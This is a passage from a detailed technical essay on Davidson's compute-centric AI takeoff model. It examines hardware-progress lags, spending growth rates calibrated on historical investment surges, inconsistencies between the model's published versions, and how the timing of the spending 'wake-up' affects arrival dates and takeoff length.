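Cumulative growth passes 10% during the eighth year, in line with Davidson's "after ~8 years". Its limit is 17%, at which computation per dollar would grow at 88%. A forecaster who applies the 88% rate from the first year will greatly overestimate the speed of AI progress.

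The starting growth rate also matters. If hardware spending starts at 4% growth instead of 5%, the industry begins with accumulated spending equal to 25 years at the current level, and cumulative spending takes about nine years to pass 10% growth. Software research has a similar but much shorter lag, because a field whose spending has grown at 20% has accumulated only five years' worth at the current level. Its cumulative spending growth reaches 23% within five years, close to the eventual 25%.

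The FTM also includes a penalty for doing research in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". If twice as many researchers work at once, they duplicate some of each other's work and produce less than twice the progress. In the model, spending X on research in a year gives an effective input of X^λ, and Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two-thirds.

The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the duplication penalty lengthens the lag. If growth is steady on each side of the switch, the penalty multiplies the lag by 1/λ. When λ is two-thirds, the speed-up that takes a little over seven years without the penalty takes about eleven. The penalty does not change how fast hardware eventually improves, because a user who assumes more duplication must also assume better returns to explain the same history.

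Hardware progress also slows before wake-up. Research budgets grew about 10% a year in earlier decades and about 4% a year recently, so cumulative spending was growing about 6% a year when Davidson wrote, and that rate was slowly falling. A later wake-up therefore starts from slower hardware progress.

Chip supply has a smaller lag. Developers train on the world's whole stock of chips, and a faster rise in annual production takes time to show in the stock. Davidson assumed the stock was about twice a year's production, so the lag slows takeoff only slightly.

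The length of the hardware lag also depends on which research counts. The FTM starts from about $80 billion of semiconductor research spending in 2022. Spending on research into AI chips was perhaps a few billion dollars, while spending on all computing and electronics research was about $400 billion. AI chip research had probably grown faster, so counting only that would mean a shorter lag and more room to expand.

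Davidson thought the narrow category was more relevant in the short run, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one in the long run, when progress requires new kinds of computing. He concluded that the FTM might underestimate hardware progress at first and overestimate it later. Since wake-up matters most in the years just after the trigger, a forecaster with short timelines has good reason to use the narrow category.

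### A one-time jump in spending

At wake-up, the FTM changes only the growth rate of research budgets, so the budgets themselves don't jump. Real investors and governments might instead double them within a year and then increase them more steadily. Davidson worried that leaving out such a jump made the model too conservative, because a jump would shorten the hardware lag and could greatly reduce the time needed to cross the effective FLOP gap.

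The same formula shows how much is at stake. If annual hardware spending doubles at wake-up and then grows at 17%, cumulative spending grows at 10% immediately instead of after seven years. The difference in computation per dollar over five years is large:

- With no wake-up and budgets growing at 5%, it rises 3.7-fold.
- With growth of 17% and no jump, it rises 5.6-fold.
- With a doubling at wake-up and growth of 17% afterwards, it rises about 20-fold.

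The faster growth rate alone adds 0.19 OOMs in five years compared with no wake-up. The jump raises this to 0.75 OOMs, close to what the training share contributes.

This is an upper estimate of what doubling the budget would do. Davidson was not sure that the research sector could use so much money productively, and his figures are for quality-adjusted inputs. Companies can double their spending in a year, but part of the money would go to higher salaries and less experienced staff because the number of experienced chip designers can't grow that fast. The penalty for parallel research reduces the effect further. With λ at two-thirds, even doubling quality-adjusted inputs raises the effective input by only 59%.

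Raising the growth rate is a poor substitute for a jump. To match the five-year effect of a doubling, a user would have to set hardware research growth at about 40% instead of 17%, which is above Davidson's range. Annual spending would then be seven times its starting level after five years, compared with less than five times with the jump, and the gap would keep widening. A user can model the jump better by changing the code so that research inputs rise by a chosen factor in the step when the share of tasks reaches the trigger, and then grow at the usual rate.

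A jump in the training share works differently because the share has a ceiling. If developers raised it tenfold at once instead of over three years, effective compute would be higher during those three years but not afterwards, except through any extra progress the more capable AI had made possible in the meantime.

### Converting yearly growth into the model's rates

Published growth figures usually give the rise over a year, and the FTM needs instantaneous rates. If a quantity rises by a fraction y in a year, the instantaneous rate is:

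g = ln(1 + y)

The two are nearly equal at low rates, which makes the mistake easy to miss, but they differ greatly at the rates that apply during the burst.

| Instantaneous rate | Rise in one year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 13.9 years | 46 years |
| 17% | 18.5% | 4.1 years | 13.5 years |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 25% | 28% | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
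| 75% | 112% | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 97% | 164% | 0.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 110% | 200% | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |

The model compounds growth continuously, so the correct entry for spending that doubles each year is 69%. If a user reads that spending on the largest training runs doubled last year and enters 100%, the model will multiply spending by 2.7 each year. Conversely, a user who reads Davidson's 97% as a yearly rise will expect spending to grow 7.6-fold over a three-year burst instead of 18-fold.

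Adding a year's percentage increase to a continuous growth rate also gives the wrong total. A user might observe that the training share rose by 112% in a year and add Davidson's 22% for world spending. The total of 134% would multiply spending on the largest run by 3.8 a year. A 112% rise is equivalent to a continuous rate of 75%, so the correct total is 97%, which multiplies spending by 2.6.

### Figures that differ between versions

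The most important disagreement is about how fast the training share grows. Davidson's summary gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but with continuous compounding, a 72% rate only doubles the share each year, and tripling it takes 110%. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about 110% (a factor of ten every two years) in its discussion of the training share but uses about 75% in its totals.

A conversion error may explain this. The 110% figure is already an instantaneous rate, but someone who mistook it for a yearly rise and converted it would get ln(2.1), or 74%. Only the lower rate fits the published totals, which are 97% a year for spending on the largest run and 0.7 OOMs a year for effective compute. With 110%, those totals would be 132% and about 0.8 OOMs, and the burst through 1 OOM of room would last two years instead of three. A user should run the model with both values.

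The *Takeoff speeds report* gives spending ceilings that differ by a factor of three. It caps world spending on computation at 10% of world output, but the next sentence is "Why 30%?" Elsewhere it still uses 30% to calculate that the largest run could cost 3% of world output, and it caps hardware research at 3%. The summary gives 1% for both the largest run and hardware research. Davidson probably lowered the main ceiling from 30% to 10% without updating every figure that depended on it.

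These differences rarely affect the date of arrival. Even if all semiconductor sales, about $550 billion a year, counted as spending on computation, they would take about 14 years to reach 10% of world output at the model's growth rate, and 20 years to reach 30%. Spending on hardware research would take about 18 years to reach 1% of world output and 26 to reach 3%. In most simulations, AI can perform all cognitive tasks before spending reaches these ceilings. The ceilings matter mainly to someone who expects AI to be very hard to develop, or who sets the trigger so low that fast growth begins decades before full automation.

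The published descriptions also differ in how they define the "conservative" and "aggressive" values. In the summary, they are the limits of the range that the Monte Carlo analysis samples from. In Epoch AI's instructions for the code, they are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, so a tenth of the samples would fall outside them. A user who enters the most extreme growth rates they consider possible will therefore get a wider spread of results under the code's definition than under the summary's.

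## Calibrating the faster growth on past investment surges

Nobody has observed how fast chip production grows when governments and investors want as much of it as they can get. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore borrows its rates from industries and research fields that faced a sudden rise in demand. Davidson called the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". A user who wants a different rate can follow the same procedure:

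1. Choose cases where demand rose so quickly that the industry's ability to expand, rather than customers' willingness to pay, limited its growth.
2. Measure growth in physical units or constant prices, and convert it to an instantaneous rate: g = ln(final level / initial level) / years.
3. Adjust for conditions that chip makers would not share, such as a tiny starting size, idle factories or a government that pays for new plants.
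4. Choose a central rate, a range and the number of years for which the growth can last.

Davidson used figures for the second step and judgement for the third. He did not estimate a duration. In the FTM, fast growth continues until spending reaches its ceiling, which takes well over a decade at his rates.

### How Davidson reached 22% for chip output

The 22% figure for world spending on computation, in effect the number of chips, comes from four kinds of evidence. Davidson drew a range from each and averaged the midpoints of three of the ranges.

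| Evidence | Measured growth | Range Davidson drew from it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5% to 20% | not used |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15% to 30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20% to 45%, US up to 80% | 20% to 30% | 25% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% | 17.5% |

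(22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 = 21.7%, or about 22%

Davidson found semiconductor revenue the least informative, since demand after wake-up would be much higher than it was in those years. Demand limited TSMC less, because a single company can take customers from its rivals. TSMC's capital spending grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested that it was adding capacity as well as raising prices. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that it could sustain 30% annual output growth for long without hiring faster.

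The factory figures assume that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one. Staff at each existing factory would have to help set up another while training people to run it. Davidson thought this assumption was aggressive, so he lowered the range. He gave little weight to the AI chip market's growth of about 30% because AI chips were probably displacing other chips from existing production lines.

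The average doesn't depend much on any one case. Dropping one of the three gives 20% to 24%, depending on which, and adding the midpoint for semiconductor revenue gives 19%. Davidson's adjustments matter about as much. Without them and without the US wartime figure, the midpoints of the measured ranges would be 21.5%, 32.5% and 24.5%, which average 26%.

He would have been surprised by a true rate below 10%, which seemed very low for a world trying its best to make more chips. He would also have been surprised by a rate above 40%, because production would then double in less than 21 months. Growing at 40% rather than 10% for five years adds 0.65 OOMs of effective compute, about a sixth of his best-guess gap of 4 OOMs.

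### How he reached 17% for hardware research

For research spending, Davidson looked at government programmes, whole research fields and individual companies. All the rates are adjusted for inflation.

| Evidence | Growth |
|---|---|
| US defence research, 1950–62 | 15% |
| US civilian research, 1950–66 | 17% |
| US space research, 1954–66 | 36% |
| All US federal research, 1937–53 | 11% |
| Semiconductor research | 10% at first, then slower |
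| Other research fields | 2% to 10% |
| ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, 2016–21 | 17% |
| Nvidia, 2016–21 | 19% |
| TSMC, recent years | 4% to 5% |

Davidson took the federal programmes as weak support for growth of 10% to 30% and the companies as weak support for about 20%, and did not average the two. He reasoned that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run would gain by spending $500 billion on research that doubled computation per dollar. The semiconductor industry was spending only about $70 billion a year on research. He also thought there were enough capable people in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three to four years.

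His central estimate was a doubling time of about 3.5 years, which he gives as a growth rate of about 17%. The correct rate is 20%, since doubling at 17% takes just over four years. The error has little effect at first because of the lag in hardware progress. Computation per dollar would rise 6.4-fold in five years at 20%, compared with 5.6-fold at 17%.

The company evidence is weaker than it looks. ASML and Nvidia were among the industry's most successful firms, and a successful company can hire experienced engineers from its competitors, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Average growth across the three companies in the table, ASML, Nvidia and TSMC, is only about 13%, and Nvidia's research spending grew at 14% over the longer period from 2005 to 2021.

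The civilian and space figures may also overlap, since US budget statistics usually count the space programme as civilian research. If Davidson's source did so, the space programme's 36% growth accounts for part of the 17%, and other civilian research grew more slowly.

One piece of evidence points to faster growth. The number of covid-19 papers rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, which persuaded Davidson that scientists can switch fields quickly when they want to. But he doubted that the newcomers added nearly as much as the existing experts. A physicist can read up on a virus and publish an analysis within weeks, but it probably takes much longer to become useful in chip design.

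Davidson set the upper limit for growth in hardware research at 35%, partly because even space research had not grown faster than that from a small base. The lower limit was 8%, a rate that research fields reach without any emergency.

Davidson chose 25% for software research. Tamay Besiroglu's counts of authors, adjusted for salaries, suggested that research inputs grew at 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs between 2012 and 2020. Davidson thought the true rates were probably lower. He took 20% as the recent rate and raised it slightly for wake-up, because software research was a smaller field than chip research and was already growing faster than 17%. He also used the 20% to estimate the return on software research, so a user who prefers 42% for recent growth would need to lower that return too.

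Davidson based his estimate for the training share on the largest AI training runs, whose computation grew about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, a rate of 210%. He subtracted 30% for cheaper computation and 30% for growth in total spending on it, which left 150% for growth in the training share. He expected slower growth after wake-up because developers would have to spread training over far more chips and manufacturers would have to adapt more production lines to AI. The 2012 runs also used so few chips that a tenfold increase was easy.

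### What the wartime figures measure

The munitions figures deserve a closer look because they have the highest midpoint of the three. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces estimates of the major powers' combat munitions output. The estimates are in 1944 US munitions prices, so they show changes in volume. The instantaneous rates below follow from them.

| Country | Output in 1940 ($ billion) | Output in 1944 ($ billion) | Growth rate, 1940–44 | Growth rate, 1943–44 |
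|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1.5 | 42 | 83% | 10% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 45% | 29% |
| USSR | 5 | 16 | 29% | 13% |
| UK | 3.5 | 11 | 29% | 0% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 26% | 23% |
| All of these and Canada | 17 | 93.5 | 43% | 13% |

The four-year rates closely match Davidson's 20% to 45%, with the US at about 80%. The total, which grew at 43%, may be the better guide, because the 22% in the FTM applies to the whole world's chip supply. The total grew fastest in 1942, at 64%, but by 1944 its growth had fallen to 13%, below the 22% the FTM assumes for decades.

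A small starting base explains much of the American figure. The US made only $0.3 billion of munitions a year in the late 1930s, although its economy was far larger than Germany's. Its munitions output grew at 74% a year from 1941 to 1944, but at 37% a year from 1942 to 1944 and 10% from 1943 to 1944.

Chip making was already a huge industry when Davidson wrote, so the US rate from 1940 is a poor guide to how fast the whole industry can grow. It is more relevant to a narrow product such as AI chips, whose production can grow by displacing other chips until AI chips take up most of the advanced production lines.

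### Converting old factories and building new ones

Much of the American growth came from factories that already existed. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) describes a refrigerator manufacturer that switched to machine guns and a maker of burial vaults that produced bombs. A car plant likewise had machine tools and trained workers it could use to build weapons. No comparable reserve of factories exists for advanced chips, which need specially built plants and equipment from a few suppliers. Davidson acknowledged this difference and took only 20% to 30% from the munitions data.

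Losman and colleagues give output figures for individual industries, which allow a better comparison. Aircraft and ammunition makers could draw on converted plants and a wide range of subcontractors. Producers of aluminium, chemicals and steel depended more on specialised plants, as chip makers do.

| US industry | Growth rate, 1939–43 | Change in output, 1943–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 91% | −47% |
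| Aircraft | 73% | +52% |
| Shipbuilding | 72% | −6% |
| Aluminium | 43% | −16% |
| Industrial chemicals | 28% | +10% |
| Steel | 18% | −2% |

The industries that relied on specialised plants grew at 18% to 43%. The munitions midpoint of 25% is near the middle of this range, which also includes the 22% that Davidson chose for chips. The range is also better evidence than the munitions totals, because manufacturers could not convert a refrigerator factory into an aluminium smelter.

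These rates may still be too high for chips, because the US entered the war with idle resources. Unemployment was about 17% at the end of the 1930s, and much industrial capacity was unused. Steel output rose 31% in 1940, probably in large part because mills restarted idle equipment, but grew only 14% a year from 1940 to 1943. If chip factories were already running at full capacity at wake-up, they could not raise output by restarting idle equipment.

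The government also took on the financial risk. According to Losman and colleagues, many businesses held back from expanding even after the US entered the war, because they feared a postwar glut. The government paid for new plants and equipment and turned them over to private companies to operate.

Chip makers have a similar fear today. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive says he is "very nervous" about investing $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, because a misjudgement would be a disaster for the company. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three years of TSMC's capital spending. Nvidia had the money to fund faster expansion, but TSMC would be left with the empty factories if demand fell short. A rate near the top of Davidson's range is therefore more plausible if governments or large customers guarantee future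 orders.

The TSMC chief executive also said a new factory takes two to three years to build. Under Davidson's doubling assumption, that implies growth of 23% to 35%. But the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and little in 2027. The FTM has no construction delay and applies the faster rate as soon as AI reaches the trigger. A user can correct for this by keeping chip output at its earlier growth rate for the first two years after wake-up.

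### Spending, prices and output

Harrison's munitions figures are in constant prices, but Davidson's TSMC figures are revenue. If customers compete for a fixed number of chips, revenue rises without any increase in computation. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that American AI companies can't get enough chips even though their spending has grown exponentially.

Some of TSMC's revenue growth probably came from charging more for better chips, and the FTM already includes that improvement in computation per dollar. Using TSMC's revenue to estimate growth in the number of chips may therefore count the same improvement twice. Wafers shipped, adjusted for the share that goes to AI, would be a better measure.

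Even in constant prices, measured growth depends on how economists choose to compare the prices of different years. Losman and colleagues show US output rising 93% between 1939 and 1944 in 1982 prices, while *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* puts the rise at 52%. Those figures imply annual growth rates of 13% and 8%. The choice matters most when the mix of products changes quickly, as it did when the US switched from consumer goods to weapons, and as it does when new kinds of chip replace old ones.

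More spending can also fail to raise output even when prices are stable. Germany increased the share of national income it spent on the war from 44% in 1940 to 56% in 1941, but its munitions output stayed at $6 billion. Harrison explains that Germany relied increasingly on recruiting soldiers, while its industrial mobilisation remained limited. An AI company that spends a growing budget on salaries, electricity and buildings would likewise add fewer chips than one would expect from its total spending.

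### Surges that ended in losses

Output or research did expand in nearly all of Davidson's cases, and several of his periods end near the peak. Space research, for example, grew at a rate of 36% for the 12 years from 1954 to 1966, which multiplies a budget by 75. But 1966 was the height of the Apollo programme, and NASA's budget roughly halved in real terms over the following years. If space research also halved by 1971, its average growth rate from 1954 would be 21%.

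Two well-documented private booms help correct for this selection. The larger was the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, when individual investors paid for almost all of the country's new railways. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) collects yearly estimates of investment and the length of line in service. The last column below is the increase in that length over the previous year.

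| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles of railway added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 104 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 293 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 595 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 909 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,400 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 687 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 589 |

From 1844 to 1847, investment grew at 72% a year, or about 66% after subtracting the rise in wholesale prices. It then fell by 70% over the next three years. Its average growth rate from 1844 to 1850 was 16%. A forecaster who measured growth only up to the peak would therefore choose a rate more than four times as high as one who included the collapse.

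The money produced railways, tripling the length of line in service in six years. The miles added each year rose until 1848, one year after investment peaked. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, puts the average construction cost at about £35,000 per mile in both 1844 and 1850, so higher costs explain little of the surge in spending. But promoters had promised to build new lines for about £20,000 per mile, and actual costs were usually 50% to 100% higher than promised. Annual revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,080 between 1844 and 1850.

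Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, as Odlyzko (2012) shows in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. Investors had usually paid only a deposit on each share, and companies called in the rest as construction went on. Once a line was half built, finishing it for a small return also seemed better than abandoning it. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway during the mania, but companies had built only about half of that by the early 1850s.

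The collapse was not inevitable. In an earlier boom, British railway investment grew tenfold between 1834 and 1839, a rate of 46%, and peaked at 2% of GDP. Share prices crashed early on, but Odlyzko finds that investors eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds. That success encouraged the much larger mania of the 1840s. Both booms grew rapidly in their first few years, so rapid early growth is of little use in predicting whether a surge will last.

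US telecommunications companies went through a similar cycle in the 1990s. Their capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, a growth rate of 19%, and peaked at a little over 1% of GDP. The real rate was higher, since network equipment was becoming cheaper for a given capacity. Spending fell sharply in 2001 and 2002, when companies were using less than 3% of their fibre-optic lines.

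McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, attributes the surge of 2000 to overoptimistic profit expectations. According to a Richmond Fed article, internet traffic was still growing about 100% a year, but this was too little to fill all the new networks. Companies cut prices to win customers, profits fell, and investors stopped supplying money. AI spending could fall in the same way even while AI use doubles every year, if companies have built for faster growth.

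### The settings each surge supports

In three of the four surges below, fast growth lasted five years or less. The growth rates are instantaneous, and those for railways and telecoms are not adjusted for price changes.

| Surge | Growth rate | Duration of fast growth | Peak share of the economy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US munitions | 83% | 3 years | 54% of national income (all war spending) | Demobilisation, with output of the whole economy down 19% in 1946 |
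| British railways | 72% | 3 years | 7.3% of GDP | Investment fell 70% in three years |
| US telecoms | 19% | 5 years | just over 1% of GDP | Sharp cuts and bankruptcies |
| US space research | 36% | 12 years | about 0.7% of GDP (all NASA spending) | NASA's budget roughly halved |

**Wartime production** supports a growth rate of 20% to 40% for chip output, for three or four years, if governments finance new factories. The lower half of that range is more plausible if chip factories are already busy. The 83% rate for US munitions is suitable only for a product that starts at a tiny volume and can take over existing plants. War spending is also a poor guide to a peacetime ceiling, because few governments would devote half of national income to AI without a comparable emergency.

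**The British railway boom** suggests a faster but shorter burst of growth. Miles of railway added each year, the closest equivalent of annual chip production, grew 52% a year from 1845 to 1848, then fell by half in one year. A user who expects private investors to drive wake-up could use 50% annual growth for three years, followed by a decline. For a forecast that covers the whole cycle, 15% to 20% is a better single rate.

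The railway figures are also relevant to the spending ceiling. Davidson based his ceiling of 10% of world output on workers' share of income, with a large reduction for other costs of running AI. Private railway investment in Britain reached 7.3% of national output for one year and stayed above 4% for four. If chip sales start at about 0.55% of world output and their share grows at 19%, they reach 3.7% after ten years. That is high by historical standards, but Britain invested a larger share in railways in the 1840s with a much poorer population.

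**US telecoms** investment supports a growth rate close to Davidson's 22%, but only for about five years and with a ceiling near 1% of GDP. It is the most relevant case for someone who expects companies to build computing capacity well before they have paying customers. The FTM cannot produce the investment cuts that followed, because its wake-up is irreversible.

**Space research** supports a high growth rate for hardware research if a government treats it as a national priority. The 36% rate fits a narrow field such as AI chip design, which started with a few billion dollars a year. For semiconductor research as a whole, the 15% to 17% rate of the broader federal programmes is a better match. Space research is the only case in the table where fast growth lasted as long as the FTM usually requires, and spending on the programme never reached 1% of GDP.

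The standard FTM has a single growth rate after wake-up, so a user has to edit the code to make a burst end. The alternative is to enter the average rate over the forecast period:

average rate = (fast rate × fast years + later rate × later years) / total years

Suppose chip output grows at 40% for three years and at 10% for the next seven. The average is 19%, and output rises 6.7-fold in ten years, compared with 9-fold at a steady 22%.

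The average rate doesn't reflect how early the growth comes in a burst, though. After three years the burst has multiplied output by 3.3, while steady growth has multiplied it by 1.9. Output remains higher under the burst for seven and a half years. A user who expects AI to automate all cognitive tasks within that time should model the burst directly, because the average rate would understate the early growth in computation.

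## Measuring how arrival dates and takeoff length respond to the trigger

Moving the trigger changes both the start of takeoff, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and its end, the arrival date. If a higher trigger delays the start by three years and the arrival date by one, AI arrives later but takeoff is two years shorter. A test of the trigger therefore has to record both the arrival date and takeoff length, because they can give opposite impressions of whether progress is faster.

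### The effect on the arrival date

A toy example shows how the trigger affects each output. It is illustrative arithmetic, not output from the FTM. It leaves out AI's help with research and uses rounded versions of Davidson's growth rates for a wake-up after 2030:

- Before wake-up, effective compute in the largest training run grows by 0.3 OOMs a year, and the training share is flat.
- For three years after wake-up, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year while developers raise the training share to its ceiling.
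- After that burst, it grows by 0.4 OOMs a year.
- The effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs.

The burst covers 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 OOMs. Let s be the effective compute at the start of the forecast and w the effective compute at wake-up, both in OOMs relative to the 20% point. If w is −1, for example, wake-up comes one OOM before AI can perform 20% of tasks. The number of years until arrival is:

(w − s)/0.3 + 3 + (4 − w − 2.1)/0.4

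Raising the trigger by one OOM adds 1/0.3, or 3.3 years, of slow growth before wake-up. It also removes 1/0.4, or 2.5 years, of growth after the burst. The net delay is:

1/0.3 − 1/0.4 ≈ 0.8 years

The 0.7 rate drops out of the calculation because the burst covers the same 2.1 OOMs whenever it starts. A later wake-up postpones the burst, but developers still get its full benefit before arrival. Comparing 0.3 with 0.7 would give a delay of 1.9 years per OOM, which is correct only if wake-up comes so late that AI can perform all tasks before the burst ends. In this example, that requires a trigger above 50%.

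The same result is easier to use in years. Wake-up comes 3.3 years later and arrival 0.8 years later, so each year of delay in wake-up delays arrival by three months. As a formula:

delay in arrival per year of delay in wake-up = 1 − (growth before wake-up / growth after the burst)

Both growth rates must exclude growth in the training share. Suppose developers are already raising the share by 0.2 OOMs a year before wake-up, so that effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year in total. The correct rate for the formula is still 0.3, because raising the share early uses up some of the room developers need for the burst. Using 0.5 would wrongly suggest that a later wake-up brings arrival forward. Each year of delay in wake-up still delays arrival by three months. But effective compute now takes only two years to grow by one OOM before wake-up, so raising the trigger by one OOM delays arrival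 by 0.5 years instead of 0.8.

Whether wake-up happens matters much more than exactly when it happens. In this example, full automation arrives 11.0 years after the 6% point if spending accelerates there and 17.7 years after it if spending never accelerates, a difference of 6.7 years. Doubling the trigger to 12% delays full automation by only about six months.

### The effect on takeoff length

If the burst ends before AI reaches the 20% point, developers cross the 4-OOM gap at 0.4 OOMs a year, and takeoff lasts 4/0.4 = 10 years. If wake-up happens exactly when AI reaches the 20% point, the entire burst takes place during takeoff. Developers then cross 2.1 OOMs in three years and the remaining 1.9 in 4.75 years, so takeoff lasts about 7.8 years.

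If wake-up comes after the 20% point, takeoff gets longer again because it begins with slow growth. With wake-up one OOM into the gap, takeoff lasts 8.6 years, made up of 3.3 years before wake-up, a three-year burst and 2.3 years after the burst.

The table converts these positions into percentages using the FTM's curve for a gap of 4 OOMs, with straight lines between its points.

| Trigger | OOMs from the 20% point | Change in arrival date | Takeoff length |
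|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.0 | 0.6 years earlier | 9.9 years |
| 3% | −1.7 | 0.3 years earlier | 9.6 years |
| 6% | −1.3 | baseline | 9.2 years |
| 12% | −0.7 | 0.5 years later | 8.5 years |
| 20% | 0 | 1.1 years later | 7.8 years |
| 30% | +0.6 | 1.6 years later | 8.2 years |
| 50% | +1.7 | 2.5 years later | 9.2 years |

Between 1% and 20%, a higher trigger makes arrival later and takeoff shorter. Raising it from 6% to 20% delays arrival by 1.1 years but delays the start of takeoff by 2.5 years, because AI then progresses at the slow rate all the way to the 20% point. Takeoff is therefore 1.4 years shorter. This saves no time overall, because the fast growth that came before takeoff now happens during it.

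Davidson's estimate that takeoff would last about 8 years without AI automation depends on when wake-up occurs. Davidson assumes that the rise in the training share covers 1 OOM of the gap, and divides the other 3 by 0.4 OOMs a year. This places the whole rise within takeoff, which is right if wake-up comes at about the 20% point. With a 6% trigger, developers would already have made more than half of the rise by the 20% point, and takeoff would last over nine years in the toy example.

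The trigger has a larger proportional effect on takeoff length when the gap is narrow. With a gap of 2 OOMs, takeoff lasts five years if the burst is already over and 2.9 years if wake-up falls on the 20% point, a reduction of 43%. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the reduction is 23%.

### How AI's help with research changes the result

The toy example keeps growth at 0.4 OOMs a year until arrival, while in the FTM growth accelerates as AI takes over research. Davidson reports median doubling times from the Monte Carlo analysis. Ten years before arrival, computation per dollar doubles every 3.1 years and software efficiency every 2.9 years, which together add 0.2 OOMs a year. One year before arrival, the doubling times are 0.3 and 0.2 years, and the total is 2.5 OOMs a year. These sums are approximate because Davidson calculated each median separately.

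This acceleration makes a late burst less valuable. Raising the training share by one OOM saves 2.5 years when effective compute is otherwise growing by 0.4 OOMs a year, but less than five months when it is already growing by 2.5 OOMs a year. If wake-up comes late, more of the available increase in training share happens when it saves little time.

To extend the example, suppose AI's help multiplies all growth except that of the training share by 1.5 in the first half of the gap and by 5 in the second half. These multipliers are invented, but they shorten takeoff with a 6% trigger from 9.2 years to 3.8, a proportional reduction close to the one AI automation produces in Davidson's simulations.

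| Trigger | Change in arrival date | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 years earlier | 4.1 years |
| 6% | baseline | 3.8 years |
| 12% | 0.7 years later | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 1.8 years later | 3.1 years |
| 30% | 2.5 years later | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 3.7 years later | 5.0 years |

Takeoff length follows the same pattern as before, with the shortest takeoff at a trigger of 20%, but the arrival date responds more strongly. Between triggers of 6% and 20%, each year of delay in wake-up now delays arrival by about five months instead of three.

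The response is also strong in the FTM because computing capacity for AIs that do research grows rapidly only after wake-up, so a later trigger also postpones some of AI's help. The example leaves this out, so it probably understates the delay.

AI automation affects spending later than it affects research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, when effective compute grows at 100%, automating a fraction f of tasks adds about f × 50% to the growth of world output, and so to the growth of spending on computation. This contribution exceeds the 22% growth from human investment only once AI automates about 45% of tasks, compared with a threshold of about 25% for research. Human budget decisions, which wake-up changes, therefore determine the growth of chip purchases for much of takeoff.

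The report treats the rates without automation as rough best guesses even with automation included, but says they are too high at the start of takeoff and too low later. Someone who wants better numbers without running the FTM could reasonably correct the toy example in the same way, with slower growth just after the trigger and faster growth near arrival.

### The published tests

Davidson and Epoch AI tested the FTM's parameters one at a time. They moved each from its "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, to its "aggressive" value, which makes it faster, and left all the others at their best guesses. Epoch AI's code then ranks the parameters by how much takeoff length changes between those two values. Davidson concluded that seven matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

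1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The return on software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate research on hardware and software than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

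Neither the wake-up trigger nor any growth rate of spending is among the seven, and Davidson's summary gives no separate figure for the trigger's effect. The toy example offers a partial explanation, since even quadrupling the trigger from 3% to 12% shortens takeoff by only about a year without AI's help and by less than a year with it.

But the ranking is by takeoff length, so it is a poor guide to how the trigger affects the arrival date. It could also miss some of the effect on length. In the first table above, takeoff lasts 9.2 years with a trigger of either 6% or 50%, but 7.8 years with a trigger of 20%, so a test that compared only 6% and 50% would find no effect. Epoch AI describes the sensitivity analysis as "superficial".

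The labels "aggressive" and "conservative" are also ambiguous for the trigger, because within most of its plausible range, a low trigger is aggressive for the arrival date but conservative for takeoff length. Davidson notes the same conflict for the effective FLOP gap. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a narrow gap speeds up takeoff but delays arrival, because AI becomes useful for research only shortly before it can do everything. Anyone who adds a range for the trigger should check which output the labels refer to.

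In Davidson's published scenarios, the arrival date is 2038 if full automation requires 10³³ FLOP, 2044 if it requires 10³⁶ and 2050 if it requires 10³⁹. The gap also differs between these scenarios, so the training requirement does not account for the whole 12-year range. Still, moving the trigger from 3% to 12% changes arrival by only 0.9 years in the toy example and 1.2 years with AI's help, so a forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on the training requirement.

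### When wake-up comes in the Monte Carlo runs

The Monte Carlo analysis varies all the parameters at once. For each of its 10,000 runs, it draws most parameters from a distribution that puts half of the probability between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw falls outside the range.

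Davidson also made some parameters correlated:

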